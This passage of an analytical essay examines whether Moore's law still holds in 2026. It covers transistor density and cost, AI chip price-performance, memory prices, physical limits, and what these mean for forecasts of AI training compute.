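The model has no term for a trend that ends. If transistor costs halved every two years for 15 years and then never fell again, transistors would be 180 times cheaper in 50 years, but the table's range for that year starts at 31,000 times cheaper. A sceptic about Moore's law expects something like this, so using the range to argue against the sceptic assumes that the trend won't end, which is what the sceptic disputes.

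Several of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied went through breaks in their trends. Those breaks made the forecasts worse, so the measured errors already include their effect. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is reasonable for horizons of up to about 20 years, which is as far as their main tests go.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" may make breaks in trends look rarer than they are because of its sample. The study started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. Of the 53 that remain, 39 are chemicals and metals, and many of those records come from a book published in 1972, the year before an oil crisis raised the price of the raw materials.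 Even in this sample, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

A forecast that extends a long trend can fail badly if the trend breaks, as it did for processor clock speed. In April 2002, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014), Intel's chief technology officer Pat Gelsinger predicted processors running at 30 GHz by 2010. His prediction fit the trend. Intel's fastest chips had gone from about 20 MHz in 1987 to 2.4 GHz in 2002, doubling every 26 months, and eight more years at that rate would have led to 31 GHz. But Intel reached 3.8 GHz in 2004 and then ran into limits on heat and leakage. By 2014, standard processors still ran at less than twice that speed.

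If clock speeds are as noisy as transistor costs, the model's 95 percent range for 2010, using the 15 years of data before 2002, is roughly 3 to 340 GHz. That is just wide enough to include the actual outcome, even though the trend stopped two years into the forecast. For 2026 the range starts at about 21 GHz, but the fastest desktop chips run at around 6 GHz. The error range therefore gave some protection against the break in the trend for about a decade and was badly wrong after that.

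Fred Pollack, who ran microprocessor research at Intel, had seen the problem coming. In 1999 he showed a chart in which the power density of processors was climbing toward that of a nuclear reactor. In 2002, knowing why the curve was rising would have helped a forecaster more than having more years of data.

### What each doubling costs

Companies have kept chip density doubling by spending more and more on research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad uses this figure to argue against the intelligence explosion hypothesis, but it also matters for forecasting how long the trend will last.

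In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. For chips, they take the growth rate to be a steady 35 percent a year (continuously compounded), which is a doubling every two years. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the average earnings of college-educated men. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold while growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year.

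The decline is hard to dispute, but its size depends on whose research is counted. A narrow definition, which counts a company's spending only in proportion to its semiconductor patents, gives a factor of 8, and a broad one gives 26. Intel alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects the company's growth. Missing some early research would exaggerate the decline, and Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including companies that have since disappeared.

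The rise in the number of researchers needed per doubling is harder to dispute than what it means. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions treating exponential growth as the normal case. It argues that after 25 doublings, the next one adds tens of millions of times as many transistors to a given area as the first did, so needing about 25 times as many researchers is a small increase by comparison. This is a fair objection to the word "harder". But the hardware arguments about AI depend on computing power growing by some factor, so research effort per doubling is the right measure for them.

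One can read the history as a reason for confidence. The industry has kept paying rising costs for fifty years because each generation of chips earned enough to fund the next. In a 1996 article, the industry analysts G. Dan Hutcheson and Jerry Hutcheson noted that many people cited the cost of new factories, then just over $1 billion, as evidence that a barrier was close. Twenty-one years later, Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* put the cost at ten times as much, "and still, there's no economic barrier!"

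The pessimistic reading is that research spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. Bostrom put spending on chip research at $20 to $30 billion a year in 1998 and remarked in a note that funding would level out sooner or later. If the required research effort keeps growing at 6.8 percent a year, the industry will need 2.8 times as many researchers after 15 years and 30 times as many after 50. Chip companies now spend very roughly $100 billion a year on research, about a thousandth of world output. Nearly tripling that is quite feasible. A 30-fold increase, even allowing for a larger workforce, would take about 2 percent of world output, roughly what the world now spends on all research.

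AI could well supply the missing researchers, but it would be circular to use hardware growth to show that such AI is coming and then use that AI to explain the hardware growth.

If research effort stopped growing, progress would slow rather than stop. Each doubling has taken about 15 percent more work than the last, so with constant effort each would take about 15 percent longer than the one before. Starting from a two-year doubling, transistor density would rise 4.9 times in the first five years instead of 5.7, a difference few people would notice. The gain would be about 40 times instead of 180 after 15 years, and about 2,000 times instead of 34 million after 50 years.

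The historical curve's smoothness is also weak evidence about what will happen when companies can no longer afford to sustain it. Among the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster usually did so less steadily, but transistors improved considerably more steadily than their speed of improvement would suggest. Mollick (2006) describes how predictions from Moore's law became the industry's production goals. Companies that aim at a target and raise their spending whenever they fall behind will produce a steady curve for as long as they can afford it.

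### The record of predicted endings

People have been announcing the end of Moore's law, or of some technology it depends on, for about fifty years. The best-documented case is optical lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found that experts had confidently predicted its obsolescence since 1977. In 1982 a trade magazine described X-ray lithography as "Optical's Heir", and IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on the technology.

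The experts' reasoning was respectable. The smallest detail that a lens can print is

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens and k depends on the optics and on the light-sensitive coating. In the late 1970s, experts took k to be about 1, the largest practical aperture to be about 0.167, and the shortest usable wavelength to be about 0.24 micrometers. These figures give a limit of 1.44 micrometers. They ruled out larger lenses because these keep the image sharp over a smaller depth, and chip makers needed a good deal of depth.

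The formula was right, but its inputs changed. Lens makers raised the aperture to 0.43, better coatings brought k down to 0.5 in the laboratory, and chip makers learned to work with less depth of focus. With those figures, the formula's limit drops to 0.28 micrometers. By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2, which implied that the most advanced chips would stop being made with optical lithography within three or four years. But chip makers were still using it twenty years later, and they brought its successor, extreme ultraviolet light, into mass production only around 2019.

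Bostrom made a forecast of this kind in 1998, when he wrote that "present silicon technology" would reach its physical limit in about 2007. He expected computing to keep advancing and listed possible ways forward, including extreme ultraviolet light, extra layers and new materials. By 2007 the transistor's insulating layer of silicon dioxide had reached its limit. It was only about a nanometer thick and leaked current badly. Intel replaced the silicon dioxide with a hafnium compound that year and went on shrinking silicon transistors.

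Mark Bohr, a senior engineer at Intel, joked that "The end of Moore's Law is always 10 years away," according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*.

Hutcheson gives his own record of betting on Moore's law as 38 wins and no losses.

This record is weaker evidence than 38 independent tests would be, because many of the predicted endings concerned the same few problems, above all lithography. It also leaves out the warning about power density, which was correct. The record does show that a named obstacle is poor evidence that progress will stop within a few years, since engineers can usually change something the forecaster assumed would stay the same, but it does not show that they always will. Moore titled a 2003 talk "No Exponential Is Forever: but 'Forever' Can Be Delayed!", according to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's "Law" prevails for 50 years*.

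### Five, fifteen and fifty years

The trend deserves considerable weight in a five-year forecast. Such forecasts are typically off by a few years of progress, a freeze in research effort would barely affect the trend in that time, and most of the technology involved is already in development. The trend could still break suddenly, as it did for clock speed, but people who know the engineering should often be able to foresee this.

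Extrapolation can reasonably go about 15 years ahead at most, and even then the central forecast of a 180-fold increase has a range of 10-fold to 3,400-fold. Bostrom chose the same horizon in 1998 without giving a calculation. The time new transistor designs take to reach the market gives it some independent support. Papers on FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin, appeared in the late 1990s, and Intel began making them in volume in about 2011. Papers on transistors whose gate surrounds the channel appeared in the mid-2000s, and Samsung began production in 2022. Forecasters can therefore find candidate designs for roughly the next 15 years in today's laboratories, but they can't tell which will be worth manufacturing.

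A 50-year extrapolation gives an argument almost no support. Farmer and Lafond note that computing has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so a constant rate may be a fair approximation only over 50 years or less. Density also faces a physical limit. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* pointed out in 2008 that another thousandfold shrinkage would run into the size of atoms. Doubling density every two years for 50 years means packing transistors about 5,800 times closer together in each direction. Transistors on the best current chips sit roughly 50 nanometers apart, so they would end up less than 0.01 nanometers apart, in a silicon crystal whose repeating unit is about 0.54 nanometers wide. Stacking transistors in layers avoids that limit, and the price of computation could fall for other reasons. But further price declines in 2076 will have to come from something other than a finer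 flat chip, and the price history of flat chips is little help in predicting how fast that technology will improve.

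## Whether Moore's law still holds in 2026

Chipmakers are still packing transistors more densely in 2026, but at the largest chipmaker's current pace, density takes about ten years to double instead of two. Transistors have probably also become more expensive since 2020. The amount of arithmetic a dollar buys on AI chips has still grown at close to Moore's old pace, because most of the improvement in these chips comes from something other than smaller transistors.

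### Density

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, names its processes as though they were shrinking lengths. N3 and N2 suggest 3 and 2 nanometers, while A16 and A14 suggest 16 and 14 ångströms, or 1.6 and 1.4 nanometers. No part of the transistors has these dimensions. The names still imply the old pace, since cutting every length from 20 ångströms to 14 would double the density. But TSMC's figure for the density increase from N2 to A14 is 1.2 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

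| Step | Density gain the company states | Volume production of the newer process |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3E to N2 | 1.15 times | Late 2025 |
| TSMC N2P to A16 | 1.07 to 1.10 times | 2027 |
| TSMC N2 to A14 | 1.2 times | 2028 |
| TSMC A14 to A13 | 1.06 times | 2029 |
| Intel 3 to 18A | 1.3 times | Late 2025 |
| Intel 18A to 14A | 1.3 times | 2027 or 2028 |

N3E preceded N2 by about two years, and A14 should follow N2 by somewhat less than three. Repeating either step at the same pace would double density in roughly ten years. Intel's steps amount to a doubling every five or six years, but Intel is starting from a less dense process. Some of the newer steps are very small. N2U, a version of N2 that TSMC (2026) announced for 2028, makes logic (the circuits that calculate) only 2 to 3 percent denser. The figures for processes after N2 and 18A are manufacturers' projections for chips that are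 not yet on sale.

Static memory (SRAM), the fast memory on the processor itself, is one limit on gains in chip density. Each SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit. TSMC's smallest cell shrank from 0.027 square micrometers in the N7 process to 0.021 in N5, then stayed at 0.021 in N3E, while logic became about 1.6 times as dense from N5 to N3E. TSMC quotes chip density for a standard mix of 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits. If only the logic in such a chip becomes 1.6 times as dense, the whole chip becomes 1.23 times as dense. Even if the logic took up no space, the chip would be only twice as dense as it was originally.

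The stall in shrinking SRAM and analog circuits may be easing a little. TSMC expects logic to be 1.23 times as dense in its A14 process as in N2, and a chip with the standard mix of logic, SRAM and analog circuits to be 1.2 times as dense. If only the logic shrank, the mixed chip would be just 10 percent denser, so TSMC's figures imply that SRAM or analog circuits will shrink too.

### The cost of a transistor

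The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson declared Moore's law dead in October 2025. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) argues that the cost of a given area of wafer (the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips) now rises faster than the number of transistors that fit on it, so each transistor becomes more expensive.

According to Hutcheson in *Moore's Law broken?*, Moore thought in the 1990s that the law would fail if the cost per area rose by more than 30 percent. When each generation doubled density, a 30 percent rise still made transistors 35 percent cheaper. A14 increases density by 20 percent, so the same rise would make them 8 percent more expensive.

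Hutcheson's example is less convincing. He supposes that density grows by 7 percent over two years while inflation of 4 percent a year raises costs by about 8 percent, and concludes that the cost per transistor must rise. It rises in current dollars, but after adjusting for inflation each transistor is more than 6 percent cheaper. His argument works only if wafer costs rise faster than prices in general.

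The cost of manufacturing a transistor is probably rising. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to manufacture in N5 and will cost about $11 in A16. Inflation since N5 entered production in 2020 would explain a rise to only about $7. A factory that processes 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion for N2 and A16, partly because manufacturers can reuse much less of their old equipment. Bajarin thinks costs had been nearly flat for some years and began to rise after N3E. His model is proprietary, and he is more confident in the direction than in the exact figures.

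TSMC does not publish its wafer prices. Press estimates of the price increase from N3 to N2 range from about 10 percent to more than 50 percent. With 15 percent more transistors per area, a transistor would be 4 percent cheaper at the low end of that range and at least 30 percent more expensive at the high end. The estimates are good evidence that the large, regular price declines have ended, but weaker evidence of how much prices have risen.

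Chipmakers who deny that Moore's law is dead usually define it by density. TSMC does so explicitly in *Moore's Law is not Dead*, a 2019 blog post that lists several ways to keep density growing. TSMC connects density to cost by noting that a chip's cost is proportional to its area, but this makes denser transistors cheaper only if the cost per area stays the same, which Hutcheson denies. Moore's own version was about cost, so Hutcheson has the better argument. Even under TSMC's definition, the two-year doubling would not hold. The research center imec, which develops processes with the major chipmakers, takes a position in between. In *Is Moore's law dead?*, it concedes that smaller chips are no longer always cheaper but expects new designs and stacked layers to keep computing power growing.

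Companies still move to new processes because AI customers pay for them. Bajarin thinks that without AI, progress at the leading edge would have slowed or stopped because costs no longer fall. If he is right, the hardware premise now depends partly on AI continuing to make money. Vinge's 2007 scenario, in which disappointing software ends hardware growth, would then be more likely.

### The price of finer printing

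Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print circuits using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. The newest machines from the Dutch company ASML are called High-NA because their numerical aperture is 0.55, up from 0.33. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*, this reduces the smallest detail they can print from about 13 nanometers to about 8, and each machine costs around $400 million. In 1995, Moore worried about the cost of production tools, which was about to reach $12 million.

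Manufacturers can also print fine details with older machines by dividing one pattern among several exposures, so High-NA saves money only where it replaces enough exposures. *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool* (Killian, 2025) gives a speed of 175 wafers an hour. A $400 million machine that runs at that speed 70 percent of the time for five years costs about $75 per exposure, excluding power, staff and repairs. Older EUV machines cost roughly half as much and are somewhat faster, so they are cheaper for a layer they can print in one exposure but more expensive for a layer that takes them three.

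High-NA machines also expose only half the usual area at once. AI processors often fill nearly all of the usual area, so designers would have to divide them or join two exposures precisely. ASML and TSMC plan to solve this by widening the masks, which carry the pattern, from 6 inches to 12, with a pilot line by 2031.

Chipmakers disagree about when High-NA machines become worth buying. ASML, which sells them, told Reuters that they were ready for high-volume production and would eliminate several costly steps (*ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips*, 2026). By July, Intel was using them for some layers of its 18A chips, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel can also print those layers on older machines. Samsung plans to use High-NA for memory chips by 2028. An executive at TSMC, the largest manufacturer,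 said in April 2026 that the company needed no High-NA machines for any process through 2029 and called them "very, very expensive". In September, TSMC said it would start using them in 2030. It will therefore have had access to finer printing for several years while judging it not worth the money.

### What a dollar and a watt buy

Price-performance has held up much better. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, divides the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid. It found that performance per inflation-adjusted dollar grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). The longer trend is slower, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

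The faster figure is a poor basis for extrapolation because the data cover essentially one change of chip generation. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then about 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The series is also so short that the estimate depends on the method. The fitted curve doubles every 1.7 years, but performance per dollar at the end of 2025 was 2.5 times its level in early 2023, which works out to a doubling every 2.1 years.

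Epoch AI scores each chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it uses, so that a chip does not score higher just because it works with shorter numbers. This correction is incomplete. Nvidia's GB300, the best-selling AI chip of late 2025, is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic but no faster at 8-bit arithmetic, and its score evidently reflects the 4-bit speed. If the score used the 8-bit speed, the rise since early 2023 would be about 2.1-fold, or a doubling every 2.6 years.

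Prices also include profit. Google's TPU v6e chip offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, partly because Epoch AI counts only what Google pays to have the TPU manufactured, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's margin. Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs at about 75 percent. If competition reduced that to 50 percent, the price would halve and performance per dollar would double, but the gain would happen only once and would not reflect any improvement in technology.

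These figures may understate progress because they measure peak arithmetic, while memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a large model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity to run AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's later overview repeats the 40 percent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29 percent a year. According to the overview, Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, which implies a doubling time of 2.5 years. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that the energy efficiency of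 computers had doubled faster than any of these rates since the 1940s, about every 1.6 years.

Smaller transistors now account for only a small part of this improvement. TSMC expects A14 to use 25 to 30 percent less power than N2 at the same speed. That is an efficiency gain of 10 to 13 percent a year over about three years.

### Where the gains came from

Nvidia's P100 chip performed about 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2016. The GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, roughly 800 times as many. The chips' published transistor counts and approximate areas make it possible to split this gain roughly into factors that multiply together.

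| Source of the gain | Factor, 2016 to 2025 | Can chipmakers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | 5 | Yes, but ever more slowly |
| More silicon in each package | 2.6 | Yes, but buyers pay for the silicon |
| Specialized circuits, with somewhat faster clocks | 15 | Only in part |
| Shorter numbers (16 bits to 4) | 4 | Hardly |

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a similar breakdown in 2023 of a thousandfold gain over the ten years up to the H100. He credited a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to skipping zeros.

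Epoch AI's trends for individual chips support the same conclusion. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman reports that performance at a fixed 16-bit precision grew by 36 percent a year. Epoch AI found that without specialized circuits and shorter numbers, performance grew by only about 20 percent a year, doubling every 3.8 years. The fivefold rise in density between the P100 and the GB300 works out to almost the same annual rate.

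Specialized circuits helped so much because an ordinary processor spends much more energy fetching and decoding an instruction than on one short multiplication. Nvidia's tensor cores, introduced in 2017, multiply small grids of numbers with a single instruction and so spread that energy over many multiplications. Once this overhead is small, removing the rest saves little more. Designers can specialize further by building chips for one type of model, but such a chip loses much of its value if developers change their methods.

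Shorter numbers take less space to store, less time to move and much smaller circuits to multiply. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. AI programs still work surprisingly well with shorter numbers, and common formats have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 1-bit number only two, so at most two more halvings are possible, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for even those. A fourfold gain over nine years is about 17 percent a year, so chipmakers will have to find a substantial replacement to keep up their recent pace.

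Chip packages can still grow much larger. TSMC already builds packages 5.5 times as large as the area a standard lithography machine can expose at once. It plans to reach 14 times that area in 2028, with about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory in one package. Chips that sit close together exchange data faster and with less energy. But ten processor chips cost roughly ten times as much as one, so larger packages raise performance per "chip" far more than performance per dollar.

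### The memory shortage

Epoch AI's price-performance figures end in 2025, just before memory became much more expensive. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips bought over 90 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025 but used only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while logic's share stayed at about 13 percent.

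These shares help explain how price-performance could improve while transistors became more expensive. If logic is 13 percent of the component cost, doubling the cost of every logic transistor adds only 13 percent to the total, while doubling the price of memory adds 63 percent.

DRAM prices then rose much more than that. The market research firm TrendForce reported a 45 to 50 percent rise in contract prices for conventional DRAM in the last quarter of 2025 and forecast another 90 to 95 percent rise for the next quarter, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). Prices rose about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and about 40 percent in the third, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. If the first-quarter forecast was right, contract prices rose about sevenfold in a year.

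The average buyer probably saw a smaller increase. UDN reports in *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* that the industry's quarterly DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion to more than $192.6 billion over the same year. Part of that rise came from manufacturers shipping somewhat more memory, so average prices rose perhaps fourfold. HBM prices are less volatile than conventional DRAM prices.

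The effect of higher memory prices on AI chip prices depends on how the chip designer sets its margin. Suppose components account for a quarter of a chip's price, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for 63 percent of component costs, and the price of HBM doubles. If the designer passes on only the extra cost, the chip becomes 16 percent more expensive, which cancels about four and a half months of progress if performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year. If the designer keeps the same percentage margin, the chip becomes 63 percent more expensive, which cancels about fifteen months of progress.

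Large buyers have already reported losses of this size. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026). Its $190 billion therefore buys what about $165 billion would have bought before, a loss of about 13 percent in purchasing power.

The shortage is probably a delay rather than a new trend. Price increases were slowing by the end of 2026, and manufacturers are expanding production. Chip designers can also use less memory per chip. Nvidia was reportedly considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its planned Rubin Ultra chip, which would let the same supply of DRAM support 50 percent more chips, each with a third less memory. That would help buyers who need more computing power, but not those whose models already barely fit in memory.

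### Physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times Landauer's minimum for a single bit. But one operation erases many bits. If it erased 1,000, for example, the gap would be a factor of 250,000, or about 18 doublings of efficiency.

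Present technology will reach its limit long before that. Chips have to charge and discharge their wires as well as their transistors, and signals need to be strong enough to stand out from thermal noise. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu took such energy requirements into account in a 2023 paper and estimated that conventional chips could become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as those of the day. That is between seven and eight doublings. If each doubling takes two to 2.7 years, chips would reach the limit between about 2038 and 2044. The 200-fold estimate is uncertain, but even a tenfold error would move the date by only seven to nine years.

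Several technologies at very different stages of development might extend progress or avoid these limits. Manufacturers already sell stacked chips, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC plans to offer A14 chips stacked on other A14 chips in 2029. Stacking fits more transistors into a given area, but each layer still has to go through the full manufacturing process, so the transistors do not become cheaper. Flash memory is an exception because manufacturers can etch through hundreds of layers at once. Nobody has a comparable method for processors. Processors also produce much more heat than flash memory, and stacking them adds no surface area to release it.

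Transistors made from sheets a few atoms thick could eventually replace silicon ones. In December 2025, Intel and imec presented several of the necessary manufacturing steps on standard-size wafers, but these transistors are still at the research stage.

Optical technology is close to wide use for moving data but far from it for computing. TSMC planned to begin producing optical connections inside the chip package in 2026, and says they use half as much power as plug-in ones. Processors that multiply numbers with light have run neural networks in demonstrations, but they still depend on electronics to store the results, and converting signals between light and electricity uses much of the energy they save.

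Reversible computing aims to avoid Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping enough intermediate results to run each step backward. Such a machine needs extra memory and has to run slowly to save energy. Researchers have built small test circuits, but nobody sells a reversible processor that can compete with ordinary ones.

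### Which arguments need which measure

| Measure | Historical doubling time | Latest figure | Source of the latest figure | Does Moore's law continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 2 years | About 10 years at TSMC's stated gains | Tom's Hardware | Growth does, the rate does not |
| Cost per transistor | Cost fell with each generation | Roughly doubling from N5 to A16 (estimate) | Bajarin | Probably not |
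| Price-performance of AI chips | 2.5 years since the early 2010s | 1.7 years for 2023 to 2025, before the memory shortage | Epoch AI | Yes, at about Moore's rate |
| Energy efficiency of AI chips | 1.6 years for computers up to 2009 | 2 to 2.7 years | Epoch AI | Yes, but more slowly |

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom rely on trends in computation per dollar to predict when brain-scale hardware will become affordable. They would find the past decade's trend encouraging, but much of the improvement came from using numbers with fewer bits and specialized circuits. Anyone who extends the trend to 2040 has to explain what will replace those sources of improvement. Whole brain emulation has an additional problem because it might need far more memory than today's AI, and memory has become scarce.

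The speed explosion requires faster processors, but clock speeds remain stalled. A 200-fold gain in efficiency allows several rounds of improvement, but not an unlimited series on conventional chips.

Gradual automation depends on running costs, so energy and memory prices matter as well as price-performance. A computing overhang also depends on how many chips companies have bought. Neither argument requires denser or cheaper transistors as long as computation gets cheaper in other ways. Thorstad is right that Moore's law is failing in its original sense, but his opponents' hardware arguments mostly rely on price-performance, which was still growing up to the end of 2025.

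## Whether AI computing power can grow without Moore's law

Developers have been increasing the computation in their largest training runs about fivefold a year, while the price-performance of AI chips has improved only about 1.4-fold a year. Higher spending explains most of the difference. Forecasters who once asked when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has now treat the price of hardware as one input among several, and over the next few years it probably isn't the most important one. But budgets, factories and power stations can't keep multiplying at this rate for long. As their growth slows, better chips will have to supply more of the growth in computing power.

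### From the price of a brain to the budget for a training run

Moravec's date for human-level AI depended on when computation would become cheap. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) still treats hardware as the main driver, but makes a separate guess about the budget. It predicts that large organizations will probably wait until a human-level AI costs between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. It also predicts that shipments of AI chips will grow by about 15 percent a year, because a fair amount of Nvidia's growth at the time looked like a fad.

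In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computation required by combining six comparisons with biology, from what one brain does in a lifetime to what all animal brains have done in evolutionary history. The resulting range spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out. She then forecast how fast computation would get cheaper, how much developers would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed.

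Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years after 2025. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending on such runs to double every 2.5 years after that, at least at first. Cheaper hardware and larger budgets would therefore each increase the computation used in these runs by about 32 percent a year. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, by which time cheaper hardware alone would have multiplied a developer's computing power by about 1,000.

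The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, answers that this was just one of many background assumptions, like no meteor hitting the Earth first. That answer seems too quick, because engineers had given plenty of reasons to expect chips to improve more slowly, while nobody had a particular reason to expect a meteor before 2050. Dropping the assumption would also have cut the projected computing power by a factor of up to 1,000. The objection matters less now, mainly because other inputs grew faster than Cotra expected, and if the computation arrives sooner, Moore's law doesn't have to last as long.

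Her forecasts of prices and spending were close to what happened, according to Astral Codex Ten. Her large error was about algorithms, which she said she had studied least. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's estimate is 3 times. Physical computing power also grew somewhat faster than she expected, so effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. An AI that needed 10¹² times the effective compute of 2020 would become affordable in about 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one.

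By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. John Crox later put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's extended version of her model and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current opinion, but the match is weak evidence for the estimate, because people who now expect AI around 2030 have seen the same growth that Crox put into the model.

### Where a fivefold yearly increase comes from

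The computation in a training run is a product of four factors:

training compute = money spent on chips × price-performance × utilization × run length

*Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025) estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip and everything it needs around it cost about $40,000 in 2024, so $1 billion pays for 25,000 of them. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent utilization (the share of that top speed a program actually achieves), the chips complete 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly four times what GPT-4's training took.

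The factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. The fivefold figure for training compute comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The 1.4-fold figure for price-performance is Dean's projection. Epoch AI has measured price-performance growth of about 1.3-fold a year since the early 2010s and about 1.5-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. Money, utilization and run length together therefore have to grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4).

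A tenfold increase in computing power takes ln 10 ÷ ln g years, where g is the yearly growth factor. At fivefold yearly growth, it takes 1.4 years. If price-performance stopped improving but the other sources of growth continued, it would take 1.8 years, a delay of less than five months. If only price-performance kept improving, it would take 6.8 years.

| Yearly growth in everything except price-performance | Years per tenfold increase if price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year | Years per tenfold increase if price-performance stops growing |
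|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times (recent) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 times | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 1.25 times | 4.1 | 10.3 |
| None | 6.8 | Never |

The end of Moore's law would thus hardly matter while spending soars, and would matter a great deal once it levels off.

Utilization and run length can't contribute for long. Utilization can at best rise from about 40 percent to 100. Longer runs help only up to a point, because a developer who starts later gets better chips and better methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length L that has to finish by a fixed date delivers effective compute proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is greatest at L = 1/r. With price-performance growing 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, r is 1.43 per year and the best length is about eight months. If chips stopped improving, the best length would rise only to about eleven months.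 Dean estimates four months for a large run in 2024.

A developer can also give one run a larger share of its chips, though OpenAI already used about 40 percent of its computing for training in 2024, by Dean's estimate. Raising utilization to 100 percent, run length to ten months and the training share to 100 percent would multiply a run's computation by about 16. That equals only about 20 months of growth at the recent rate, and no developer could reach those limits in practice. After that, nearly all the growth has to come from buying more chips or better ones.

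### How long spending can keep growing

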